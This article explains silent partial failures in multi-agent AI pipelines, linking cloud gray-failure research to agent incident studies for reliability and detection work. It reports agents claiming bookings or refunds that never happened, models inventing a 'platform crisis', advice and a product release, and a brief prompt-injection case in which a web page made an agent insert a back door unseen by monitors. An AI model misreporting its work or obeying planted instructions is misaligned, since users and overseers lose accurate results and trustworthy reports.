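# Detecting silent partial failures in multi-agent AI pipelines

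## How can a pipeline of AI agents fail while every part reports success?

A multi-agent AI pipeline is a set of AI agents, tools and ordinary programs that pass work to one another to finish a task. A silent partial failure occurs when part of the pipeline does its job wrongly but the system keeps running and raises no error. The user receives a wrong result, or nothing, while the operator's dashboard shows no problem. Engineers of large distributed systems met a similar problem before anyone built pipelines out of language models. They called it gray failure, in which a user experiences a failure while the system's own monitor reports that it is healthy. They traced it to differential observability, meaning that different observers reach different conclusions about whether a system works. Agents add another difficulty because much of what they pass to one another is prose, which can be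 false even when it arrives on time and in the right format.

### A small pipeline

An agent is a language model with instructions, memory and tools that chooses its own next steps. Researchers still disagree about the definition, but this one is close to that in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which requires a prompt, a running conversation that serves as the agent's state, and a way to act on the outside world. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the agent harness, feeds it input, runs the tools it requests and returns the results. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers.

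For *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering pipeline with three agents. An orchestrator assigns work to the other two and collects their results. At each step, it chooses whether to look for information, inspect a source, use the files that came with the question, run a computation, or give a final answer. A search agent returns summaries of sources, and an execution agent processes files under a time limit. A tool call is a request to a program outside the model, such as a request to open a web page.

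The pipeline records each run as a trace, the sequence of its agent steps, model calls and tool calls. Each entry holds a run identifier, a time, the event type, the agent's role and the content. An operator would normally add health checks, which automatically test whether a component is running and responding. One kind is a heartbeat, a short signal that a component sends at regular intervals. Another is the status code in a web service's reply, where 200 means success and 500 means the server failed.

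In one run, the orchestrator ordered a search on Ali Khan, winners of the James Beard awards for American restaurants, and a New Mexican restaurant. It repeated and refined the search twice, then had the search agent open the same product page twice. Every step returned "ok", no tool raised an error, and the run ended with the status "final_ok", so an operator reading the statuses had no reason to investigate. Yet Li and colleagues found that the similarity between the final answer and the evidence in the trace was effectively zero. Their rough text-matching score can miss a valid inference, so this result does not prove the answer wrong.

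### Five levels of "healthy"

An engineer who calls a pipeline step "healthy" can mean at least five things, and each allows a different kind of problem.

| What is true of the step | How an operator can tell | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The process is alive | Heartbeat, open network port | It may return nothing useful |
| The request returned | Status code, response time | The reply may answer a different request |
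| The output has the right format | A parser or a schema | The fields may hold false values |
| The agent says the task is done | Its closing message or status field | The claim may be untrue |
| The task is done | The state of the world, such as a row in a bookings database | Nothing, if the task was the right one |

Ordinary monitoring covers the first three. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in Google's guidance for engineers who run large services, recommends four measurements above all others: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how much demand there is), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how full the service is). A program can collect nearly all of this without interpreting any replies. Format problems reach the same dashboards because a parser throws an exception when it receives malformed output. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for the data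 that programs emit about their own operation, counts an exception as a failure in its *Recording errors* document.

Google's chapter counts a reply with status 200 and the wrong content as an error. It says only end-to-end tests of the system can detect this kind of error, whereas a check at the load balancer, which spreads requests over servers, catches complete failures fairly well. So the gap between the second row of the table and the last existed before agents, and it affects them too.

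The fourth row is newer, because ordinary programs seldom describe their own success in sentences. An agent's claim to have finished is a self-report, which may not match the outcome. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this mismatch false success and gives a similar case, in which an airline agent announces a $686 refund but the database has no record of it.

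Li and colleagues' pipeline shows the same gap. The orchestrator marked an answer as usable for 98 of 165 questions. A language model graded 30 of those answers, ten from each level of difficulty, against the reference answers and judged 12 correct. The sample is small and the pipeline ran on low-cost model settings, so we can't use this result to estimate how often a stronger system would be wrong. It does show that the orchestrator's mark was a poor indicator of correctness in this pipeline.

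Tools can also report success while returning a wrong result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query scientific databases. The test queries contained plausible mistakes in the name of a filter, such as "organism=human" where the database expects "human[orgn]" in the search term. Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one such filter and returned the count for the unfiltered query, with status 200 (success) and no warning. The largest of these counts was 691 times too high. With other mistakes included, such as a typing error in a date, 11 of the 15 failed silently in some way. An agent that copies such a count into its answer and reports the task complete gives a wrong answer, even though it has accurately reported what the API returned.

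A second program can monitor the fifth level for a flight booking by querying the database. A literature summary has no such record to check against. According to Anthropic's guide, experts may disagree on whether research is comprehensive, and the reference material keeps changing. Many of the tasks people give to agents are similarly hard to check.

### The empty verdict

*The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet*, a blog post by the operator of a security pipeline, follows one failure through all of these levels. A SOC, or security operations centre, watches an organisation's computers for attacks. The pipeline uses one language model for every analyst role and posts a card to a team chat room for each alert. Each card gives a verdict, the reasoning, a recommended action and a button for a human to approve anything destructive, but one afternoon the cards stopped appearing.

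The machine serving the primary model had gone down, so the operator's wrapper program sent requests to a backup model on a second machine, as it was designed to do whenever the primary refused a connection. When the next alert came in, the agent responsible for the verdict requested an object with four fields: a disposition ("benign", "suspicious" or "malicious"), a confidence score, the reasoning and a recommended action. The backup model replied with status 200, but its reply parsed into a verdict with no disposition and no reasoning.

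In the next stage, the program posted a card if the disposition field held anything. Otherwise, it treated the alert as having nothing to report and moved on. The same thing happened to every alert that followed.

The room stayed silent for most of an hour, even though the service was up, the scheduler was running, processor load was normal and the last call to the chat system had returned 200. The first sign of trouble was a colleague asking whether the bot was "having a slow day". The operator then lost about twenty minutes checking the chat system for an expired access token, a rate limit and a stuck scheduler. The logs showed that each alert had run through to the end without producing a card, which suggested that the problem lay in the verdicts. The operator finally listed the open network ports and found nothing listening on the primary model's port.

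The operator's claim that the empty verdict passed as valid output is hard to reconcile with the code in the post, which declares all four fields as required. A strict validator would reject an object that lacked them. The operator's account is the only evidence that the verdict passed. The post also describes a single incident in one system, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

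The failure depended on two design choices, each sensible alone. The failover kept the system running, which hid the dead machine, and the card-posting program treated an empty verdict as "all clear". If that program had rejected empty verdicts, the first one would have raised an error immediately. After the operator's repair, a verdict without a disposition or reasoning now raises an error, which alerts a human and lets the pipeline retry. The operator also runs a synthetic alert through the whole system on a schedule and gets a page if no card appears.

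However, the new rule only checks that the fields aren't empty. If the backup model had written "benign" for every alert, with two plausible sentences of reasoning, the cards would have kept coming, the room would have looked busy, and a real attack would have gone unnoticed, labeled benign.

### Silent, partial and semantic

The imagined "benign" is a semantic failure, in which an output's meaning is wrong but its form, timing and status are all correct. Silent partial failure is a broader term that also includes the empty verdict, which a stricter format rule catches, and a scheduled agent that never starts and so produces no output. A semantic failure stops being silent once a check or reader flags it.

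*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one agent system in daily use, defines silence a little differently, as an error signal that "never reaches a human in actionable form". That fits the refused connection, where the wrapper received the error but no person saw it. It fits a wrong "benign" less well, because the pipeline may contain no error signal. Wu calls a failure "fail-plausible" when a language model turns an internal error into fluent, false output.

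The easiest failure to handle is a crash. In distributed systems theory, a fail-stop fault is one where a component halts and the others can detect that it has halted. At the other extreme, a component with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages to different partners. An agent that confidently returns a false answer falls on the Byzantine side, even if nobody intended harm. Refusals and handoffs to a human are closer to a crash, as Advani observes, because they leave the problem visible.

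A silent partial failure differs from an ordinary wrong answer mostly in who or what receives it. A person who asks a chatbot for a museum's opening hours may doubt the reply and can check it. In a pipeline, the output often goes to a program or another agent, which takes it as input and builds on it. By the time a person reads anything, the original error may be several steps back. Cemri and colleagues count any run that does not achieve its task's intended objectives as a failure, which covers both loud and silent cases.

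Sabotage differs from accidental failure in intent, but it can leave the same records. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent told to tidy up some code. While searching for documentation, the agent reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and inserts a back door. An application-level monitor records a successful "execute script" call, and an operating-system-level monitor records a process writing to a file. Neither record shows that the agent has departed from its task. Intent still matters when designing a check, because an attacker, unlike a faulty backup model, can study the check and shape the output to pass it.

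### What an agent trace records

Whether the trace could have revealed the empty verdicts depends on what it recorded. OpenTelemetry is drafting conventions for what such a trace should contain, which still have the status "Development". Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes the span (the record of one operation within a trace) for each agent invocation. The span has fields for the agent's name and version, the model requested and the model that answered, the number of input and output tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), the reason the model stopped writing, and the type of error if the operation ended in an error. The longer list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes the arguments and result of each tool call and the name of the workflow.

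In the security pipeline, these fields would have recorded the backup model's name in place of the primary's, and an operator could have spotted the change by comparing the afternoon's records with the morning's. OpenTelemetry advises against recording an error on an operation that recovered from it through a retry or other handling, so the verdict request would show no error after a successful failover. The refused connection could appear only on a separate record of the call to the primary, if the wrapper made one.

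Recording the text of prompts and replies in a trace is opt-in, since the text is likely to contain personal data. Without it, nobody can judge from the trace whether a verdict made sense. Even with full content recorded, the trace would show the inflated count from a database that ignored a filter as the result of a successful tool call.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an evaluation event that can record correctness. The event has a score, an explanation and a label, for which "correct" and "incorrect" are among the suggested values. An evaluator has to supply these, and it may be a person, a program with access to the right answer, or another language model. The standard does not specify how the evaluator should reach its judgement.

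## What did distributed-systems research learn about failures that monitors miss?

Engineers who run cloud services expect parts to break, so they keep several copies of data and programs and replace a copy when they detect that it has died. This works as long as a broken part stops running. In *Gray Failure* (2017), Huang, Guo and colleagues argued that the major breakdowns they saw in Microsoft's Azure cloud tended to begin with a part that kept running. It might drop network packets at random, slow down badly, or raise errors that didn't stop the program. The failure detector still counted it as healthy, so nothing replaced it. In their talk on the paper, they attributed most of the service incidents they had seen in Azure to this kind of failure, based on experience rather than a count.

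### The observer and the application

Their model has four roles. The system provides a service, such as storage or a data-centre network. Inside it, an observer gathers evidence about whether the system is working, by sending probes or collecting reports, and a reactor acts on that evidence, for example by restarting a machine. Applications, which can be websites, other large systems or people, use the system from outside and assess its health separately, from the slow replies and errors they receive. One program can play two roles. In Azure's storage service, the same manager assesses the storage machines and removes the bad ones.

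Two questions then produce four cases. Does the observer see a problem, and does at least one application see one?

| | Every application finds the system good | At least one application finds it bad |
|---|---|---|
| Observer finds it good | Healthy, or with a minor latent fault | Gray failure |
| Observer finds it bad | Fault tolerance at work, or a false alarm | Crash |

A gray failure occurs when the system isn't working well enough for at least one application, but the observer still reports it as healthy. Differential observability also covers disagreements that show fault tolerance is working, such as when the observer detects a dead disk but the system switches to a copy before any application is affected.

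Huang and colleagues also considered definitions based on symptoms, such as poor performance, intermittent bugs and slow decline. A definition based on disagreement covers all of these and directs engineers to the gap between what the monitor measures and what the user experiences. AWS adopted the same definition in *Gray failures*, its guidance for cloud customers.

A single fault can move from one case to another. In *Gray failure*, a summary of the paper, Adrian Colyer (2017) gives the example of a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory and never releases it. At first the leak causes no problems. Later the applications slow down, but the observer still detects nothing wrong with the machine. Eventually the machine goes down, and the observer detects that too. An intermittent fault can repeat this cycle many times.

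Heartbeats can mislead a monitor because a modern server program does many things at once. In the simplest case, described in The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), one thread keeps sending heartbeats while the thread that should answer requests is stuck. *Gray Failure*, a talk for reliability engineers by Huang and Li (2024), describes a real instance in ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed programs use to coordinate their work. A brief network problem left the lead server's request processor stuck partway through writing out data. Its heartbeat thread kept running, so the other servers never elected a new leader. The stuck server also still replied "imok" when a client sent the standard health query, "ruok".

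### Three failures in Azure

Azure rents out virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical one. A small monitoring program inside each virtual machine reports to another on the physical machine, which reports to a controller for the whole cluster. When a virtual machine crashes, its reports stop and the controller has it rebooted. But in some incidents, the virtual machine kept running with severe network trouble. Its reports still arrived because they travelled inside the physical machine instead of over the network. The controller recorded the virtual machine as good even though its owner could not log in, and Colyer recounts that nothing happened until a user reported the problem.

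The second case concerns the core switches of a data-centre network, which offer many alternative routes between any two servers. Neighbouring switches route traffic around a core switch that has crashed, but they usually keep using one that drops packets at random. A simple web server exchanges one message at a time, so its traffic seldom passes through the bad switch. A search engine is more exposed because it sends requests to many servers at once and has to wait for nearly all of them.

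Suppose each switch independently has a probability *p* of delaying the packets that cross it. A search whose packets cross *n* switches avoids delay only if none of them delays its packets, so the chance of a delay is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*, or about 39% when *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 50. The paper has a related formula for one switch that is already faulty. If a search sends *m* requests and each takes one of *n* core switches at random, at least one request crosses the faulty switch with probability 1−((*n*−1)/*n*)^*m*, or about 87% for 50 switches and 100 requests.

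Huang and colleagues concluded that extra switches, installed to improve reliability, can reduce it. Murat Demirbas (2019), in *Paper review. Gray Failure*, objects that this has little to do with redundancy. With redundancy, any one of several parts is enough, but the search needs all of them to work. The Paper Trail adds that more hardware brings more faults even if the system detects every one. Both objections seem right, though a gray failure does more damage than a crash here because the bad switch stays in use. Similarly, when an agent pipeline's answer depends on every step being right, each added step is one more that can go wrong.

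In the third case, one machine in the storage service was running out of free space, and a bug kept the storage manager from detecting it. The manager kept sending the machine data until it crashed. The machine rebooted with as little space as before, received more data and crashed again. After several crashes, the manager classified the machine as beyond repair and removed it. The remaining machines had to take over its data and load, so more of them ran low on space and failed in the same way.

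While the machine was short of space, customers' virtual machines got disk errors, but the manager still classified the machine as healthy. The manager detected the problem only when the machine crashed, and it did not detect that the shortage was the cause. Its response, which would have been reasonable for a broken machine, made the shortage worse.

Noticing the disagreement doesn't show where the fault is either. An Azure virtual machine accesses its disk over the network from a separate storage cluster, so a storage or network fault can crash it. If no detector catches the original fault, the crash appears to come from the computing cluster. Huang and colleagues knew of cases in which the teams responsible for different parts blamed one another because nobody had clear evidence of the cause.

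### Hardware that slows down instead of stopping

A fail-slow fault leaves a component working but well below its expected performance. It becomes a gray failure if applications suffer from the slowness and the monitor misses it. For *Fail-Slow at Scale* (2018), Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues collected 101 reports of such hardware faults from 12 institutions, and a later journal version covered 114 reports from 14. Engineers and operators wrote the reports as free text about incidents they remembered vividly. Each institution reported a given cause once, however often it recurred, and the study left out slowdowns that engineers already expect. We therefore can't estimate how common these faults are from the reports, but the reports do show how varied the faults can be and how hard engineers found them to trace.

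Vibration from faulty fans slowed some disks in a data centre to 100 kilobytes a second, although the same disks read 100 megabytes a second when tested in an office. In another case, drives kept disappearing from a storage cluster because an operator rocking in an office chair beside it was knocking them loose.

Faults often changed form before they became visible. Memory hardware corrects the occasional flipped bit, and networks resend lost packets. Each repair takes time, so when these errors become frequent, they appear as slowness rather than as corrupted or missing data. When a power supply failed completely, processors dropped to half speed because the backup could not deliver enough power. Gunawi and colleagues accept that hardware should hide rare errors, but they want it to expose frequent ones to the software and monitoring above. Demirbas goes further and says that a system should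 never mask a fault without recording it somewhere. The failover in the security pipeline broke this rule by masking the dead machine without recording the failure.

The effects could spread far from the cause. In one computer, a fan stopped, the other fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks. In a cluster of 100 machines, one network card's speed fell from a gigabit to a kilobit per second. Tasks waiting for it kept their slots on healthy machines, so there were none free for new jobs, and the whole cluster slowed.

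A common defence is to compare tasks with one another and start a second copy of any that lags. Gunawi and colleagues explain how this can fail in Hadoop, a system that splits large computations across many machines. If two tasks both read from a machine with a bad network card, they are equally slow, so Hadoop starts no second copy of either. In an experiment of this kind, the researchers slowed a 30-machine cluster from 170 jobs an hour to one within four hours.

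The two versions of the study give these shares for the time it took to find the faulty hardware:

| Time to pinpoint the fault | 101 reports | 114 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 1% | 1% |
| Hours | 13% | 10% |
| Days | 13% | 11% |
| Weeks | 11% | 18% |
| Months | 17% | 23% |
| Unknown | 45% | 37% |

In the larger set, the time was weeks or months in about two thirds of the reports that included one. That time includes diagnosis, so in some cases people may have known for long before then that something was slow. Operators often lacked access to the relevant measurements, such as the state of a power supply. One manufacturer failed for months to reproduce a slowdown because it tested at sea level and the fault appeared only at high altitude.

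More sensitive alarms alone would not have solved this. One contributor's team raises an alert only when a response takes about ten thousand times longer than normal, such as 100 seconds or more instead of the usual 10 to 20 milliseconds. The team reasons that people who get used to ignoring false alarms will ignore real ones too, so a slow machine can go unnoticed for months.

### Poor detectors and undefined service

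Nearly all these failures caused errors or delays for whoever depended on the faulty part. Mogul, Isaacs and Welch (2017), in *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures*, describe one at Google that began when a router falsely reported that a lightly used link was 100% full. The services that collect such reports accurately passed the figure on to the program that controls how fast servers may send. That program tried to slow the servers until the reported figure came down, but it never did. Some servers risked losing network access even though every service involved was "available".

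This is the cloud case most like an agent that passes on a false summary. In theory, a system can tolerate *f* copies of a component that give false reports by running 3*f*+1 copies. Mogul and colleagues call this infeasible for routers and recommend that the receiving software detect anomalous inputs instead. Anomalies are easier to detect in link traffic, which engineers can measure in other ways, than in a paragraph of analysis.

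Demirbas questions whether differential observability explains anything. In his view, gray failures arise because nobody specified healthy behaviour completely. If engineers had written down that a customer must be able to log in, they would have built a detector for it. His explanation fits the virtual machine case well, because a login attempt from outside would have exposed the fault.

Huang and colleagues call a failure extrinsic when the observer does its job badly, which an engineer can fix. They call a failure intrinsic when each component sees only part of the system and no single one has enough evidence to detect it. They also count failures as intrinsic when they arise because correct service is hard to define and measure. For example, a network that loses 2% of its packets may be acceptable for email but useless for another application. They consider it impractical for a cloud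 provider to track how every customer uses the system.

*Nines are Not Enough* (Mogul and Wilkes, 2019) supports this with experience from Google, where the two found service objectives "insanely hard to specify". Even a promise about a virtual machine's monthly uptime leaves open whether "up" means that the machine exists, that its operating system is running, or that someone can reach it from the internet. Customers want different things and often can't describe them in terms a provider can measure. Demirbas is right that a complete specification would expose the gaps in a detector, but for many services nobody knows how to write one.

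Both kinds occur in agent pipelines. The empty verdicts were extrinsic, and the operator fixed them with one rule. Whether a literature summary is comprehensive is an intrinsic question, because experts disagree about the answer.

Huang and colleagues proposed four ways to narrow the gap. A monitor can measure more than whether a component is up, and it can send probes that imitate what applications do. The system can also combine observations from many components and look for patterns over time. Huang and Li's talk covers several tools built on these ideas, including Panorama, which makes a program report the errors it encounters when interacting with other programs.

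### Who notices in an agent pipeline?

The four roles carry over to agents without much strain:

| Role | Azure storage | Agent pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| System | The storage service | The agents, tools and programs that turn a task into a result |
| Observer | The storage manager | Heartbeats, status codes, format checks and dashboards |
| Reactor | The storage manager | Retry and failover code, an orchestrator that reassigns work, an engineer on call |
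| Application | Customers' virtual machines | Any agent or program that uses the output, and the person who asked for it |
| Gray failure | Virtual machines get disk errors while the manager considers the storage healthy | Someone who uses the output finds it wrong or missing while every check passes |

An agent can have more than one role, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. The orchestrator is an application relative to the search agent, whose output it uses, but it is part of the system relative to the person who asked the question. When the orchestrator in Li and colleagues' pipeline marked an answer as usable, it acted as a poor internal observer for that person.

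In the security pipeline, the observers were the service status, the scheduler and the record of successful calls, and the reactor was the failover program. The applications that depended on the verdicts were the program that posted cards and the people who read them. The program accepted the empty verdicts, so neither application detected a problem until a colleague who read the cards asked about the silence. On a strict reading of the definition, the gray failure began with that question, although alerts had already been going missing.

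*MeshHeal* (2026) defines gray failure in networks of cooperating agents as a condition in which an agent stays available and returns valid responses but does some tasks worse than it normally does. Other agents can't observe this condition directly and have to infer it from outputs. The definition covers declines that nobody has noticed or complained about, but it assumes a known normal level of performance. It excludes an agent that has always been bad at a task and a capable agent that makes one serious mistake.

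The definition by Huang and colleagues has another weakness that matters more for semantic failures, which is that it only covers failures somebody notices. If the backup model had called a real attack "benign", the system would have looked healthy to the observer and probably to every application. In the table of four cases, that result belongs under "healthy, or with a minor latent fault", even though an attacker would have been inside the network.

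The table fails here because neither of its questions covers whether the output is correct. For a cloud service, complaints are a reasonable substitute for that check. A virtual machine that can't reach its disk gets an error, and a customer who can't log in will probably notice. But a false summary looks like any other text, so an agent that receives one can carry on working. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes the observer of a fail-plausible failure as "not starved of signal" but supplied with a counterfeit one.

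Complaints can also be false alarms. When a user rejects a correct but unwelcome answer, or an agent wrongly flags a sound result, the situation meets the definition of gray failure even though nothing is broken.

Not all silent failures in agent systems are semantic. Of the 24 incidents Wu classified from one system, 16 left no text for a user to read because, for example, a job had never been deployed or a process had died. Reading the output more carefully would not have revealed these failures, but the older methods fit them fairly well, since somebody expects a result and it doesn't come.

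Some wrong outputs are eventually discovered. A customer who was promised a $686 refund will at some point check a bank statement, and the case then moves from "healthy" to gray failure. Other errors may stay hidden much longer. Mogul and Wilkes point out that the loss of stored data can go unnoticed for years or decades. A false claim in a report that nobody checks may never be discovered.

This means that neither collection of incidents can show how many wrong results everyone accepted. Gunawi and colleagues strongly believed that many more slow machines had gone unnoticed than they could report. Wu's first study includes only incidents that someone had discovered and fully investigated, so it omits any failure that was still silent.

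Huang and colleagues recommend combining reports from more observers, which helps when one observer has evidence that the others lack. For example, a neighbouring machine may detect that its messages are getting no answer. But when ten agents have all read the same false summary, approval from more of them adds no evidence.

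## What do silent failures look like in a running agent system, and who notices them?

The most detailed record of silent failures in a working agent system is Wu's June 2026 study, *When Errors Become Narratives*. It covers a personal assistant that has run on a single Mac since early March 2026 and exchanges messages with its user through WhatsApp and Discord. The assistant can use language models from eight providers. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which read a store of more than 1,100 notes and send the user a digest of what they find.

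Wu had tested the system extensively. By June it had 4,286 unit tests, which each check a small piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which test whether the whole system still follows a set of written rules. Between 9 April and 2 June, 22 incidents got past all of them. To count, an incident had to reach the live system, continue for a time while every automated indicator stayed green, and lead to a full written investigation, or postmortem. Obvious crashes were routine work and did not count.

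Wu designed, owns and operates the system. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped build it, co-wrote the postmortems and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu and Claude also classified the incidents, and no independent annotator repeated the work. The postmortems and code are public, so outsiders can check the dates and counts, but the causal explanations are harder to verify. The frequencies describe one system over eight weeks, and Wu does not expect them to hold elsewhere.

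### Five ways for an error to escape notice

Wu first sorted the incidents by the job that failed, but abandoned this because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs. The final five classes describe how the error went unnoticed.

| Class | Incidents | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Platform quirk | 1, plus 6 smaller events | The code is right, but the live machine behaves differently from the one used for development | A standard text tool on the Mac stopped at an invalid character and took the monitoring script down with it for seven days |
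| B. Wrong assumption | 4 | The code relies on a layout or an input format that the live system doesn't have | A program looked for a registry file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| C. Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | One layer discards the error, or several layers strip out its cause | An exhausted usage quota reached the operator as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
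| D. Fabrication | 4 | Text that is not evidence gets into a model's input, and the output presents it as fact | The "platform crisis" described below |
| E. Skipped step or blind instrument | 8 | Nobody completed an operational step, or a diagnostic tool could not see the fault | A finished and tested daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler |

The class C example shows how an error can reach someone and still be useless. A backup provider refused a request because daytime jobs had used up its free quota, and its reply gave that reason. The program that forwards requests wrapped the reply in a 502 error, the next program never read the body of that error, and a third reduced what remained to a code and a short phrase. The evening digest failed this way two days in a row. Wu counts this as a silent failure, even though an alert reached a person, because nobody could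 act on the alert. Wu accepts that others might classify two or three of the incidents differently.

The classes also overlap. A platform quirk stopped the monitoring script (class A), but the script stayed down for a week because nothing was monitoring it (class E). The count for each class is approximate because there was no second annotator.

### The platform crisis

One of the assistant's nightly jobs, called "dream", looks for patterns across about 290 notes. A language model first extracts "signals" from the notes, and a second model call then looks for themes that connect them. One night the job went wrong as follows.

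1. Some text that the system had collected from the web contained half of a two-part character code. On its own, the half is not a valid character.
2. The job tried to write the text into a request for the first-stage model. The writing routine failed at the bad character, and the request broke off partway through.
3. The program that forwards requests rejected this one with status 400, which means that a request is malformed.
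4. The job's logging function printed the error to standard output, the same channel from which the calling script collected its results. The script took the error message for a signal.
5. The script saved it, and the cache of signals filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
6. The second-stage model received these lines with an instruction to find connections between them. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", Hugging Face being a website where developers share AI models.
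7. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu made four kinds of repair, including cleaning up invalid characters and warning the models about polluted input. The most important one changed a single instruction so that diagnostic messages went to a separate error channel instead of mixing with results.

Wu's claim that every component behaved as designed is too generous, since Wu elsewhere blames a logging bug, and a routine that fails on one bad character isn't working properly either. The forwarding program did respond correctly, with a plain error. The system had a usable error signal at step 3 but lost it at step 4.

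An experiment in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) partly explains why the second model didn't treat a list of error messages as a sign that something had broken. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system and a travel-booking service, and in most runs Kraishan made one tool call go wrong. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in 58.8%. That figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Adding a line to the prompt that told agents to check each result made no measurable difference.

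Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the channel in which an error arrives than to the content a tool returns. If this is right, it would help explain why the model treated the cached lines as subject matter, since they were worded like errors but arrived where data would normally appear. The models in the experiment are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which may detect more of these errors.

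### Fail-plausible failure

The digest is a clear case of what Wu calls fail-plausible failure, in which an internal error becomes fluent, false output. Wu contrasts this with gray failure, in which the monitor gets no signal of the fault rather than a false one.

Cloud monitors get false signals too. The stuck ZooKeeper server, for example, kept returning "imok" to its health query. Agent failures differ because the false signal also reaches the user. The "platform crisis" digest arrived on schedule and read well, so its reader, unlike a cloud customer waiting on slow replies, had no obvious reason to complain.

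The other three incidents in class D fit the definition less exactly. In one, a watchdog program posted a system alert, and the runtime saved it in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert, and told the user to change a privacy setting on the Mac. The model had made this advice up, but weeks later Wu found that the same sort of setting was causing a real problem in another part of the system. A check that tested only whether the advice was plausible could have passed it.

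In another incident, a weekly review job could not reach its language model and fell back on a simple filter, which sent out leftover headings as though they were findings. The job's status file recorded that a model had done the work, because the code always wrote that. The output looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

In the last case, a model writing an evening digest was given a list of research papers relevant to the user's project as background. The model inferred that the project must have been released, and announced a public release under a version number that existed only in an internal change log. Its input was all true but didn't include an explanation of what the list was for.

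The four cases share a cause that is broader than the definition. In each, the software put text where a model or a reader would mistake it for something else. Wu therefore treats fabrication mainly as a fault in the system around the model and tries to prevent it by keeping diagnostics out of data, removing alerts from chat history and labelling the source of all text that goes into a prompt. Wu puts instructions not to invent facts last. After Wu introduced these defences, the targeted patterns of fabrication in one job fell by 53% to 92%. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the system was also changing in other ways.

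### Thirteen hours without a reply

The longest failure to answer the user began when the agent finished handling an alert and wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md. The software that runs the agent reserves that filename, although the file looked like an ordinary place for notes. If the file contains anything, the software starts a regular check-in and instructs the model to reply with a short acknowledgement code when nothing needs attention. The gateway, which passes messages to the user, deletes that code from anything it sends.

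For the next 13 hours, the model answered each of the user's messages with only the code. The gateway deleted the code, so the user received nothing.

The claim that every part worked as designed holds up well here. The agent was allowed to write files, and the check-in and the gateway both followed their rules. Nobody had considered what would happen if the model could write to the file that controlled its own replies. Wu's repair has another program intercept any attempt by the model to write to that file and leave a harmless placeholder.

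This incident involved a language model, but it was the same kind of gray failure that older systems have. A test message from outside would have exposed it quickly, much as a login attempt would have exposed Azure's unreachable virtual machines. Wu puts the incident in class E, but nobody had skipped a step and no instrument had given a false reading. This is another sign that the classes fit the incidents only loosely.

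### How long the failures lasted

Wu reports failures that stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, and Wu's October 2026 follow-up paper puts the median at several days. Both the 13-hour and 60-day figures call for some caution.

In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive kept failing with a permission error. Over several weeks, Wu and Claude tested and rejected six explanations, including the disk's format and a loose connection. The real cause was that macOS denies full disk access to programs started by its scheduler. The diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction, so they returned nothing. Their empty output didn't show whether there was nothing to find or access had been denied, and the system recorded it as normal.

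Elsewhere in the study, Wu calls this episode a 60-day investigation. If it was an investigation, somebody knew for much of that time that the backups were failing, and the 60 days include both the time before discovery and the time needed to find the cause. The slow-hardware reports that Gunawi and colleagues collected also combine these two periods.

The study also describes a nine-hour gateway outage, shorter than the stated minimum. Three alarms should have caught it. A quiet-hours filter suppressed the first, the second logged a warning without alerting anyone, and the third was a restart script that reported success without checking whether the gateway was running.

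Wu finds that how long a failure lasted depended little on the code's complexity. Ordinary bugs tended to be found at the next run. The failures that lasted for weeks were in places where no test ran, such as operating system permissions, the step between writing a job and scheduling it, and the monitors themselves. This is only a pattern in 22 incidents, but it matches the cloud cases, in which each part passed its own check and the problem was between the parts.

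### Who noticed

A person reading the output as a user found roughly 70% of the failures. Ordinary remarks, such as "this digest looks shallow" or a complaint that yesterday's analysis had not arrived, led to the discoveries. Wu then set aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's output, with no coding allowed, and continued to find more failures this way than the automated checks did.

The figure is a rough estimate. Wu labels the shares "qualitative", gives no tally by incident, and lists the share for another category, failures found when code ran on the live machine, only as "high". The reader was also unusually attentive, having built the system and knowing what its output should look like. A customer who had never seen a good digest might not have noticed when one was shallow.

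Tests discovered almost none of the incidents, but this follows from how Wu chose them, since a fault that a test caught before release never became an incident. Still, at least 22 failures occurred in eight weeks despite thousands of passing tests. A program that ran the governance checks also looked for their code in the wrong field, so for months 67 of them ran nothing and passed. Wu discovered this only by breaking a rule on purpose and seeing that the new check for it did not fail.

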